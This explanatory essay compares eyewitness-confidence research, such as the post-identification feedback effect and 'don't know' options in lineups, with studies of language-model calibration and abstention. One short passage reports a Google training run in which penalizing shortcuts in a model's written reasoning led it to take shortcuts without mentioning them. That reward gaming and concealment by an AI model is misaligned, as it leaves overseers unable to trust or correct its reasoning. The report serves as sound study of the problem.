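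Accuracy at a given coverage is the most direct measure for abstention. The evaluator fixes the coverage, which is the share of questions the model must answer, lets the model skip the ones it is least confident about, and counts how many of the remaining answers are right. Repeating this at every coverage level produces a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes as the model answers more questions.

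The 100-question example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. The model gives the same answers in each row below, and only its stated confidence differs.

| Confidence stated on the two halves | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Area under the ROC curve | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 99% and 70% | 0.245 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 90% |
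| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 60% |

The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain, since it can only skip questions at random. The overconfident model in the middle row has a far worse calibration error and almost the same Brier score, yet it ranks its answers as well as the first model. An evaluator who used only calibration error would prefer the last model to the middle one, even though the middle one is better at choosing which questions to skip.

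A model that has to apply a confidence target itself needs more than good ranking. With a target of 50%, the overconfident model would answer every question, because it states 70% even on the half where only 30% of its answers are right. It would score 20 points, while the first model would abstain on that half and score 40. Such overconfidence is a practical concern, because several studies cited in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found it in language models both before and after reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards.

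A developer can correct the overconfident model by testing it on many questions and then reading its "99%" as 90% and its "70%" as 30%. This works only while new questions resemble the tested ones. A court can't do the same for a witness, who usually makes only one identification, so there is no record to compare it with. Even when people answer many questions, a record from one task may not apply to another. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a study in which the correlation between each person's confidence and accuracy averaged .48, but they doubt that results from verbal learning apply to crime witnesses.

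No such correction can help the model that always states 60%. At a confidence target of 50% it answers all 100 questions, and at 75% it answers none.

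## What feedback does to confidence

We can correct a model's percentages, or rely on a witness's, only if the same evidence keeps producing the same stated confidence. A single remark after the answer can change that confidence. In Jennifer Thompson's case, the effect of such remarks was mixed with the effect of rehearsal, but Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield isolated the effect of remarks in a 1998 experiment.

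### "Good, you identified the suspect"

Wells and Bradfield showed volunteers security footage of a gunman and asked them to identify him in a photo lineup that did not include him, so every pick was a mistake. They randomly assigned the witnesses to three groups. After the pick, the experimenter told witnesses in the first group "Good, you identified the suspect", told those in the second that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and told those in the third nothing. All of them then answered eleven questions like those witnesses face at trial.

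The most important questions were about how certain witnesses had been when they chose, how good their view of the gunman had been, and how closely they had watched him. The remark came after all of these events, so any difference it made to their answers was a distortion of memory. Smalarz (2015) points this out in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, a doctoral thesis on remedies for the problem.

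Praise raised witnesses' answers to ten of the eleven questions. The certainty they remembered having rose by 1.56 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), which is a very large effect. Being told that the suspect was someone else had a much smaller effect, and later accounts disagree about whether it lowered remembered certainty. Most witnesses denied that the remark had influenced them, but Wixted and Wells report that it affected them as much as it affected those who admitted its influence.

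The distortions matter in court because American judges use the same answers to decide whether an identification is reliable. Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, a judge who finds the police used a suggestive procedure can still admit the identification if, for instance, the witness was certain, had a good view and paid attention. But a suggestive remark makes witnesses report greater certainty, a better view and closer attention, which helps the identification pass a test meant to guard against the effects of suggestion.

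Wells and Bradfield's explanation is that witnesses don't store a record of how sure they were. When asked, they work it out from what they know by then, so a witness who has just heard that she was right may infer that she must have had a good view. In a 1999 experiment, witnesses who spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty, view and attention before the feedback were largely protected from its effect. But in a 2009 study, Quinlivan and colleagues waited a week before asking the questions, and the protection was gone.

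Giving witnesses time to think before they receive feedback may not protect them from its effects. In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, Wells, Olson and Charman (2003) tested 253 students who had watched a man drop a bomb into an air shaft and then picked an innocent man from six photos. Some received feedback immediately and others two days later. Among those who received it immediately, some answered the questions the same day and others after two days. Praise distorted their memories to a similar degree in every case. An officer who congratulates a witness two days after the lineup may therefore do as much harm as one who does so immediately.

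### The size of the effect

By 2014 there were 20 published studies with about 7,000 participants from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia. Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), in *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later*, combined them in a meta-analysis. The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides that previewed the results, lists the effects of praise in standard deviations:

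| What witnesses reported | Rise after praise |
|---|---|
| Certainty at the time of the choice | 0.98 |
| Willingness to testify | 0.98 |
| Having a good basis for the choice | 0.90 |
| Ease of the identification | 0.86 |
| Quality of the view | 0.58 |
| Attention paid | 0.48 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.98 means the average praised witness remembered being surer than about 84% of those who received no praise. The effect is more striking at the top of the scale, where jurors are most likely to believe a witness. Smalarz reports that 6% of mistaken witnesses claimed at least 80% confidence without feedback, compared with 29% after praise.

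A shift of one standard deviation should produce about that jump. On a bell curve, the top 6% lie more than 1.55 standard deviations above the average. If everyone moves up by 0.98 standard deviations, the same cutoff is 0.57 above the new average, and about 28% of people exceed it. A moderate change in the average can therefore multiply the number of very confident mistaken witnesses by almost five.

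The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Wright and Skagerberg (2007), in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes at a British identification suite, before and after the witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. This feedback was true, unlike the praise in the experiments, but the suspect may not be the culprit. The police can reliably tell a witness that she picked a wrong person, because they know which people in the lineup are fillers, but they can't reliably tell her that she picked the right one.

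### Why uneven inflation damages the signal

Praise raises a witness's confidence less when she has picked the right person. This is probably because a witness who clearly recognizes the culprit can rely on her memory, while one who is guessing has little besides the officer's reaction to rely on.

In the 100-question example, the model was right on 45 of the 50 questions it answered with high confidence and on 15 of the other 50. Suppose that praise moves 20 of its wrong low-confidence answers, but no right ones, into the high-confidence group. Overall accuracy stays at 60%, but accuracy at high confidence falls from 90% to 64%, because that group now contains 45 right answers and 25 wrong ones. With fewer errors left in the low-confidence group, accuracy there rises from 30% to 50%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures discriminability, falls from 0.81 to 0.56, close to the 0.5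 that guessing would give.

Moving 20 of the 35 low-confidence errors is more than the experiments suggest. In the meta-analysis, praise moved about a quarter of the less confident mistaken witnesses above 80% confidence. At that rate, about nine of the model's errors would move, and its accuracy at high confidence would fall to 76%.

Feedback would do less harm if it raised confidence equally for correct and incorrect answers. The answers would stay in the same order of confidence, and anyone who knew the size of the increase could subtract it. When the increase is unequal, knowing how much to subtract requires knowing whether the answer is correct, which is what the confidence was supposed to indicate.

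A recent experiment makes it possible to measure the damage. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, showed 1,565 people the staged soccer assault used in Therre's experiment, followed by four lineups, two of which contained a culprit. After each decision, participants saw one of two messages, chosen at random. One praised them and said that most people had given the same answer. The other called their answer unexpected and said that most people had given a different one. Participants then rated their confidence. The table, calculated from the published counts, treats ratings above 70% as high confidence:

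| | After discouragement | After praise |
|---|---|---|
| Right picks made with high confidence | 242 of 618 (39%) | 375 of 623 (60%) |
| Wrong picks made with high confidence | 152 of 1,298 (12%) | 497 of 1,337 (37%) |
| Accuracy of confident picks, suspects only | 87% | 77% |
| Accuracy of confident picks, fillers included | 61% | 43% |

Confident right picks were about one and a half times as common after praise as after discouragement, while confident wrong picks were more than three times as common. The increases were similar in percentage points (21 for right picks and 25 for wrong ones). The increase for wrong picks did more damage because there were twice as many wrong picks as right ones, and few wrong picks were confident after discouragement.

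Feedback did less damage to the ranking of picks by confidence than to the meaning of "high confidence". With confidence sorted into low, moderate and high, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.65 after discouragement and 0.62 after praise. A court that knew every witness had received praise could therefore require more confidence before believing one. But some witnesses receive praise and others don't, and usually nobody records which.

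Bell and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate recognition from guessing. They estimated that participants recognized the culprit in 30% of the lineups that contained him. High confidence was 72% as likely after discouragement as after praise when participants had recognized him, but 24% as likely when they had guessed. The estimates also imply that about a quarter of the correct picks were lucky guesses or choices of a suspect who happened to stand out, which helps explain why praise raised confidence even in correct picks.

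Everyone in this experiment received feedback, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from discouragement. Each participant also saw both messages, which may have made the contrast stronger than it would be at a police station.

### Unintended cues

An officer can influence a witness without saying anything about her choice. In *Lineup Administrators' Expectations*, Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) randomly assigned volunteers to act as witnesses or as lineup administrators. They led some administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position and told the others nothing about where he was. The culprit was not in any of the lineups. Every administrator had a script and instructions not to depart from it.

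Witnesses who picked the person their administrator expected reported much more confidence than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation. On videotape, the administrators' tone or body language after the choice differed depending on whom they had expected the witness to pick. Yet all the administrators believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of witnesses believed they had received none. In a real case, a lawyer who asked either person about feedback would have been misled, even though the person answered sincerely.

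Later interviews can add to the problem. In a 2011 experiment by MacLean and colleagues, volunteers who acted as investigators made up their own questions for witnesses. More than half asked leading questions about confidence, such as "so you are pretty confident in the choice you made?" If an investigator writes down the answer as the witness's confidence, the record will partly reflect the question.

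### Blind administrators and early records

The standard remedy is to meet two of the pristine conditions by using a blind officer, who does not know who the suspect is, and recording the witness's confidence immediately. An officer who knows who the suspect is can influence a witness without meaning to, as the administrators in Garrioch and Brimacombe's experiment did. In a national survey published in 2013, however, only 31% of American police agencies said they used blind officers.

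*Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence*, a study published in 2021, showed that officers could influence witnesses even in lineups that counted as double-blind. Blinding also doesn't prevent feedback after the lineup. A detective may congratulate the witness, or she may learn that the police have charged the man she picked. After that, only the record made at the lineup preserves her first statement.

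Courts have little chance of undoing the effect of feedback. In a 2014 experiment, Smalarz and Wells showed people videotaped testimony from witnesses to a staged crime. Viewers believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of both when the witnesses had been praised. In a later experiment, cross-examiners challenged witnesses about the praise, and 84% of those who had been praised admitted that it might have affected their answers. Viewers still believed accurate and mistaken witnesses equally often.

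In her thesis, Smalarz found no benefit from showing people a witness's early statement. She recorded some witnesses on video before they received praise and showed the recordings to some of the people judging their testimony. This did not protect the testimony or help viewers correct for the praise. However, praise had not impaired viewers' judgment in that experiment, so the recordings had little to correct. The evidence supports making an early record but does not show that jurors will use it well.

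Asking a witness twice is not necessarily harmful. Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019), in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, showed 1,474 people the same lineup twice, between one and five days apart. Highly confident identifications were highly accurate both times. But every face appeared in both lineups, so the suspect was no more familiar than the fillers, whereas Thompson's second lineup repeated only Cotton's face.

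### Feedback within a conversation

Feedback from a user becomes part of the text that a language model responds to. It can change the next reply, but it does not change the model's weights, so it has no effect on anyone else's conversation. Feedback during training changes the weights, so it can affect the model's replies to everyone.

Bayes's theorem, which gave the odds of guilt after an identification, also shows how much a remark should change confidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time agrees. Agreement is 2.33 times as likely if the answer is right (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so the odds rise from 2.33 to 5.44, and the model should now be 84% sure. If the adviser disagrees, the odds fall to 1, or 50%. But if a user says "great answer" to everything, the praise is as uninformative as it was in Wells and Bradfield's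 experiment. It is equally likely after a right or wrong answer, so the model should stay at 70%.

In 2025, Kumaran and colleagues compared the language models Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview with this standard. The models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, relative to advice that supported them. They also became more confident in an earlier answer, and less likely to change it, when they were shown that it was theirs.

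Witnesses respond differently, in that praise affects them strongly and contradiction has little effect. With a chatbot, an unfounded objection may therefore do more harm than praise. If a user asks "are you sure?" about a correct answer, the model may abandon it, and the user may then take the retraction as evidence that the answer was wrong.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measures a model's confidence by giving it one of its own answers in a fresh chat and asking whether the answer is correct. Moon was studying how models respond to stated scoring rules, not to praise, but the same method would keep a user's reactions out of the measurement. It works like a blind administrator, except that developers can also use it after the feedback, whereas nobody can make a witness forget an officer's remark.

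### Feedback in training

According to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model's expected calibration error on a multiple-choice test rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show which part of it caused the increase.

Leng and colleagues found a possible cause of overconfidence in language models. Reward models, which learn from people's preferences and score a language model's answers during training, tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were right. A language model trained on these scores learns to sound sure. The effect resembles that of confirming feedback on an eyewitness, because the reward depends partly on something other than accuracy.

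Moon compared successive training stages more closely in four families of small open models: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. The next, preference optimization, trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Moon gave the models 500 multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of correct answers. A model that gave its choices an average probability of 80% and got 70% right would score 0.10.

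Overconfidence was 0.093 higher after preference optimization than after supervised fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.101). This increase is substantial, but it may not apply to all models, because the four families have related training methods and data, and their models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Moon compared models that were already released, and so couldn't isolate which feature of the preference stage raised their confidence.

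Some of this overconfidence may be easy to correct. Moon cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that models trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature. Raising the temperature makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme. For a question with two options, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so 95% becomes about 81% and 70% becomes about 60%, but the order of the answers by confidence stays the same. If one temperature can fix a model's calibration, training has inflated its confidence in a regular way without destroying its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

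Moon also cites less reassuring results. In a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, confident errors became more common over the training stages of Tulu 3. In other work, later training sometimes made confidence more useful and sometimes less. Developers therefore need to measure both calibration and discriminability after each stage.

Feedback can also lead a model to disclose less. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

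### Feedback that depends on the truth

One objection is that these are all examples of bad feedback, and that people need good feedback to become well calibrated. Weather forecasters, for example, regularly find out whether it rained. In a 1980 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, the researchers showed them how their stated confidence compared with their accuracy and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Calibration clearly improved, mostly after the first session.

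But better calibration did not improve their discriminability, the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. P. George Benson and Dilek Önkal found the same in 1992 with people who predicted football results. Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence but did not improve discriminability. Another group that received feedback on discriminability did not improve on any measure.

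*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared two kinds of feedback on judgments about art history. Some participants learned how well their confidence had matched their accuracy, and others received information about the art. The first group became less overconfident, but their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the second group improved at this but became more overconfident. People who learn more about a subject may be more likely to overestimate how much they know.

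In an earlier experiment, teaching people about a task also seemed to improve their calibration, but perhaps only because it made the questions easier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European handwriting from American. The trained group got 71% right and was better calibrated than an untrained group, which got 51% right. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and they are best calibrated when they get about 70 to 80% right. The trained group's score fell in that range, so its calibration could have improved without any gain in self-knowledge.

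Telling people whether each answer was right has had mixed results. In a general-knowledge test with 150 people, this feedback did not significantly reduce overconfidence. On difficult perceptual tasks, it improved discriminability but not calibration. People may find it harder to see a pattern in their errors from one result at a time than from a summary of 200 answers.

The objection is therefore right about calibration, but only when there are many answers and someone knows which are correct. Developers can often meet both conditions by testing a model on questions with known answers. The police can meet neither, because a witness usually makes one identification and nobody yet knows whether the suspect is guilty. A person rating a chatbot's answers sees many of them, but if she can't check them, her approval may depend on how sure they sound. Even accurate rewards may not teach a model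 when to abstain, because a reward for right answers alone ignores the model's stated confidence.

Even true feedback can do harm if it comes before the statement of confidence. If an officer tells a witness that a suspect's DNA matched, she may justifiably become more confident, but her confidence is then no longer independent of the DNA evidence. Similarly, when a user tells a chatbot what he believes and then asks how sure it is, its confidence in agreeing may partly reflect what he told it, so he can't treat it as a second opinion.

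## Whether permission to say "I don't know" improves judgement

If unsure witnesses declined to choose anyone from a lineup, fewer would become confident in a mistaken identification after being praised for it. Witnesses are already free to say "I don't know", but they rarely do, so several psychologists have tested whether explicitly offering that answer helps. Researchers can give a language model the same option by adding a sentence to its prompt.

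### Monitoring and control

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe how people decide whether to report something they remember. A person retrieves her best candidate for an answer and judges how likely it is to be right (monitoring). She then gives the answer only if that probability meets a criterion (control). She sets the criterion according to the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

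A person's quantity score is the share of all the items that she gets right, and her accuracy score is the share of her reported answers that are right. A witness who names three of the five people present at a crime scores 60% for quantity and 100% for accuracy. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her accuracy falls to 75% and her quantity stays the same. The "accuracy" that Kalai and colleagues criticize in language-model benchmarks is quantity in this sense.

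Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that half of her candidate answers are right. These figures follow from their assumptions:

| Criterion | Answers reported | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (must answer) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 73% | 65% | 47% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 41% |
| 80% | 27% | 90% | 25% |

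As the criterion rises, the same gain in accuracy requires a larger loss of quantity. Raising the criterion from 0 to 30% adds 15 points of accuracy and reduces quantity by only 3 points, because nearly all the withheld answers were wrong. Raising it from 50% to 80% adds another 15 points of accuracy but reduces quantity by 16.

Their 1994 experiments had shown much the same pattern. When an error cost as much money as a right answer earned, people who could skip questions were 19 points more accurate than people who had to answer, and their quantity was only 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Other participants would lose all their winnings for a single wrong answer. Their accuracy was a further 15 points higher, but their quantity was 13 points lower. A quarter of them made no errors.

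These gains depend on good monitoring. In another simulation, Koriat and Goldsmith removed any link between confidence and being right. Accuracy then stayed at 50% however many answers the person withheld, so withholding only reduced the number of right answers she gave. By contrast, a witness who remembers very little, but knows exactly which details she can trust, can report only those and be perfectly accurate without withholding any right answers.

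*No Special K!* (2007) applies signal detection theory to the decision to give or withhold an answer, using SAT questions and a penalty of either 0.25 or 4 points for an error. In that theory, good monitoring, meaning the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, is a kind of discriminability. An option to withhold answers lets people use the monitoring they have, but there is no obvious reason it should improve that monitoring.

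### A button for "don't know"

In 2012 Nathan Weber and Tim Perfect published two experiments on witnesses, which they summarize in The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine for trial consultants. They thought other researchers had neglected the "don't know" reply because of the false assumptions that witnesses realize they can decline to decide and that unsure witnesses pick nobody.

In the first experiment, 420 people watched a film of a crime and later saw one photo of either the culprit or an innocent man. Some had to click "Yes" or "No", some also had a "Don't know" button, and the rest typed a reply in their own words. Only 2% of the 139 people who used their own words said they didn't know, compared with 19% of the 140 who had the button. So people seldom think of saying "I don't know" unless someone offers it as an option.

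The button made both identifications and rejections more accurate, and it did not reduce the number of correct identifications. In the second experiment, 439 people viewed lineups of six photos, and the button had the same effect on identifications. But fewer people correctly rejected the lineups without the culprit, because some said "don't know" instead. Weber and Perfect consider this loss unimportant, since the witness accuses nobody in either case. The difference doesn't matter for an arrest, but a clear rejection may help an innocent suspect more than a "don't know" does.

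Reducing errors without losing correct identifications would be an exception to Steven Clark's rule that correct and false identifications rise and fall together. The simulation suggests a less surprising explanation. If only the least certain fifth of witnesses abstain, few of them would have been right, so the loss of correct identifications is small and easy to miss. The photo experiment had only about 70 people for each combination of instructions and photo, so even a difference of 15 percentage points can be due to chance.

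In a response in the same issue, the psychologists Jonathan Vallano and Steve Charman pointed out a practical benefit. A witness who guesses and picks a filler loses credibility for any later lineup, while one who says "don't know" can view another. Charman and a colleague had also found fewer false identifications and no loss of correct ones in an experiment. But he and Vallano warned against sweeping conclusions, because sequential lineups had looked just as good in early studies and later turned out to have a drawback.

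### Larger experiments without a benefit

*Providing witnesses with an option to say "I'm not sure"* (Jalava, Smith and Mackovichova, 2021) repeated the single-photo test with 2,003 people recruited online and 721 students. Some participants had a clear view of the culprit and others had a degraded one. Those with the poor view opted out more often, as we would expect if people can monitor their own memories. Participants who had the option also reported higher confidence in their decisions. But the option did not help them tell the culprit from an innocent man or make their identifications more reliable.

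Charman then ran three studies funded by the US Justice Department, which released the report, Charman (2025), *Testing a 'not sure' instruction to reduce the harmful impact*, several years after data collection ended. In a pilot with 322 students, 47% of those without the option picked someone from a lineup that didn't include the culprit, compared with 26% of those who had it. Whether the option said "not sure" or "don't know" made no significant difference. But when an instruction before the lineup also mentioned the option, 43% picked someone. The difference between 26% and 43% could be chance in such small groups, but it gives some reason to distrust the large drop from 47% to 26%.

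In the next study, some witnesses also heard that the culprit's appearance might have changed since the crime. Police often give this instruction, and it makes witnesses more willing to pick someone. Charman hoped that the "not sure" option would counteract this effect. Participants did no better than chance at recognizing two of the four culprits, so the analysis included only 1,097 of the 2,137 participants.

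The option to say "not sure" didn't reduce mistaken picks. Among witnesses who had heard that appearance can change, it lowered correct identifications from 31% to 14%. Abstentions can hardly explain the whole drop, since only about 10% of the witnesses given both instructions said "not sure". The two instructions together may have confused people, or the drop may partly be chance. Witnesses were poor at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones whether they had the option (area under the ROC curve of .57) or not (.58).

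The last study is the most informative because participants recognized all four culprits better than chance. Charman showed 2,097 Black and white participants a man stealing a laptop, who was either of their own race or the other. When participants could say "I don't know", 19.3% did, almost exactly the same share as in Weber and Perfect's photo experiment.

| | Without the option | With the option |
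|---|---|---|
| Picked someone when the culprit was absent, same race | 44% | 50% |
| Picked someone when the culprit was absent, other race | 60% | 51% |
| Area under the ROC curve, same race | .75 | .73 |
| Area under the ROC curve, other race | .67 | .72 |
| Area under the ROC curve, everyone | .71 | .73 |

The overall difference between .71 and .73 was not significant. The option to say "I don't know" did significantly reduce mistaken identifications of people of another race, whom witnesses usually remember less well. It may also have improved witnesses' judgement of these people, but the rise from .67 to .72 could be due to chance. The study can't rule out a small benefit, but it should have been large enough to detect a big one.

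An Estonian study, *The effects of an explicit "Don't know" response option on identification decisions*, also found no significant effect on lineup decisions. It is weaker evidence because its comparison group came from an earlier experiment.

Most lineup experiments offer no "not sure" option, while real witnesses can always say they aren't sure. Charman's results suggest that this difference doesn't distort the experiments' findings. He also thinks police might still use the option to make witnesses more cautious, since it did not make their judgment worse overall.

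### Caution without better recognition

In these experiments, the option probably raises the criterion without changing discriminability. A witness who would have picked a man with 20% confidence now says she isn't sure. A court could get the same result without the option by ignoring identifications made with 20% confidence. Such identifications already count as weak evidence in the ROC curve, so removing them doesn't raise the curve. This would also explain the higher confidence that Jalava and colleagues found, because the people who still decide are, on average, surer.

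A group of psychologists in Düsseldorf has studied caution with the model that Bell and colleagues used to separate recognition from guessing. It assumes that a witness recognizes the culprit with probability *d*. If she doesn't, she may pick the suspect because he stands out, with probability *b*. If that doesn't happen either, she guesses with probability *g*, and her guess lands on any one of the *n* faces with equal probability. So the chance that she picks the culprit is

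*d* + (1 − *d*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *g*/*n*]

The chance that she picks an innocent suspect is only the part in square brackets, reduced slightly because witnesses occasionally detect that the culprit is absent. Researchers can use the numbers of culprits, innocent suspects and fillers that witnesses pick to estimate each probability separately. Menne, Winter and colleagues checked the model against eight published data sets in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* (2022) and found that its estimates changed as they should.

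The group has not tested a "don't know" button, but the instruction that Therre and colleagues gave some people, to pick someone only if very certain, should act in a similar way. The results below are for lineups that showed all six faces at once, so only the instruction differs:

| | Neutral instruction | Instruction against guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of recognizing the culprit (*d*) | 28% | 21% |
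| Estimated chance of guessing otherwise (*g*) | 45% | 29% |
| Culprits identified | 36% | 29% |
| Innocent suspects identified | 12% | 8% |
| Share of identified suspects who were guilty | 75% | 79% |

The instruction clearly reduced guessing. Recognition fell from 28% to 21%, but the researchers conclude that the instruction left it unchanged because the drop just missed statistical significance (*p* = .054). *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model* also found that instructions had a strong effect on guessing but no significant effect on recognition.

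That conclusion is probably a little too favorable. If only guessing had changed, identifications of culprits should have fallen by about 2 percentage points by the formula, but they fell by more than 7. In all four of Therre and colleagues' comparisons, which covered large and small lineups and two ways of showing the faces, the estimate of recognition was lower with the stricter instruction. The model treats recognition as all or nothing, but in signal detection theory it comes in degrees, and a higher criterion also keeps witnesses who recognize the culprit only faintly from identifying them. Discouraging guesses therefore probably prevents some identifications based on real recognition too.

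### Whether a confidence rating comes too late

Weber and Perfect argue in The Jury Expert that asking for a confidence rating can't replace the option to say "I don't know", even if the option only removes the least confident identifications. The rating comes too late, because the witness has already committed herself. People who have made a decision look for reasons to support it and play down reasons against it, so their confidence grows. A witness who can opt out judges her memory before she has a choice to defend.

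Their example is Jennifer Thompson's later certainty, but an immediate record of her first, hesitant words would have preserved her doubt. Charman's results also count against the argument. His participants rated their confidence after deciding, so if commitment had distorted the ratings, an earlier chance to opt out should have improved the ROC curve, but there was no clear improvement.

Weber and Perfect also argue that "don't know" is unambiguous, while lawyers can dispute what "moderately sure" or "50%" means. This is an advantage, but it comes from discarding information. Witnesses who are 55% sure and 95% sure may both pick someone, and without a rating nobody could tell them apart. The option also lets each witness decide how sure she must be to answer. With a rating, the police can follow up a tentative identification and a court can still refuse to convict on it. An officer can use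 both methods by offering the option and asking everyone who makes a decision how sure she is.

### Telling a model that it may abstain

*I-CALM* applies Koriat and Goldsmith's distinction between monitoring and control to language models. The researchers used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. After each abstention, the model still had to give its best guess, so the researchers could see which answers it was withholding. Lineup experiments usually can't reveal this.

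In one condition, the prompt simply told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. The arrows compare a plain question with one that included this permission, and the last two columns show what the models withheld when they had it:

| Model | Questions answered | Errors among given answers | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 29% | 53.3% → 22.0% | 53% | 88% |
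| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% → 70% | 44.4% → 32.5% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% → 0.2% | 68.3% → 12.1% | 99% | 100% |

The same sentence made one model somewhat cautious, made another decline most questions, and made the third, Llama, decline almost all of them. A developer who looked only at errors among the answers given would still rate Llama best.

GPT-5 mini had some ability to choose which questions to abstain on. Out of 100 questions, it answered about 29 and got 23 of them right (78%). Of the 71 answers it withheld, about 26 (36%) would have been right. Whether it should have withheld them depends on the stakes. At a confidence target of 50% it gained from abstaining, but at 20% it would have done better to guess.

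The researchers also had Gemini state its confidence, then discarded its least confident answers until about the same share remained as when it had permission to say "I don't know", roughly 70%. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, so random abstention would score 0 and perfect abstention 1. Permission alone scored 0.31, and discarding the least confident answers scored 0.33. For this model, permission had about the same effect as a cutoff on stated confidence, much as the "not sure" option seems to for witnesses.

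The full I-CALM prompt combines a request for a confidence rating, a list of points for each outcome and five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. At the same coverage, it scored 0.38 for Gemini. The researchers report an average improvement of 28.7% over confidence cutoffs across the three models, but most of this came from Llama, whose score rose from 0.28 to 0.49. For GPT-5 mini, the cutoff did better than the prompt, scoring 0.48 against 0.44.

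Asking for confidence helped, which Weber and Perfect's argument would not suggest. When the researchers removed that request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25% and its score from 0.44 to 0.30. The model had become more cautious and less selective. Permission to abstain seems to work better for a model when the prompt also asks for a confidence rating.

### Telling a model the stakes

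A model that is allowed to say "I don't know" still needs a rule for when to say it. The I-CALM prompt included a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average. This exceeds 0.4 only if *p* is above 0.7, so a model trying to maximise its average score would answer only when it was more than 70% sure.

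None of the three models was that careful. The published rates imply that GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21, while a program that always replied "I don't know" would have earned 0.40. Under the same scoring, GPT-5 mini would have earned about 0.45 when it was simply allowed to say "I don't know" and told nothing about points. The researchers don't claim that models maximize expected points, but these totals show that announcing the stakes did not lead the models to decide as the scoring warranted.

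*I-CALM* also reports tests that multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. When all three payoffs rose in proportion, its behavior hardly changed, which is correct because the confidence threshold for answering stays the same.

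In November 2026, Moon published a direct test of whether models follow a stated threshold. Moon told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold, such as 75%, and that abstaining would earn 0.75 points. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of their training. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

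At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention. Offering these models a reply affected their abstention rate far more than changing the threshold did.

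Moon also checked each question for consistency, because the jump from 20% to 91% doesn't by itself show that the models had become careful about the threshold. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. The higher threshold might have raised a model's estimate of its own chances, which would excuse some reversals, but that would be a strange response to a higher standard.

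The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't judge their own chances of being correct. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness, where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly, the models averaged 0.037. Poor monitoring therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the models barely used the threshold even when they were told the probability. However, some of them partly trusted their own estimate over the stated one, and they did better (0.18 on average) when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one.

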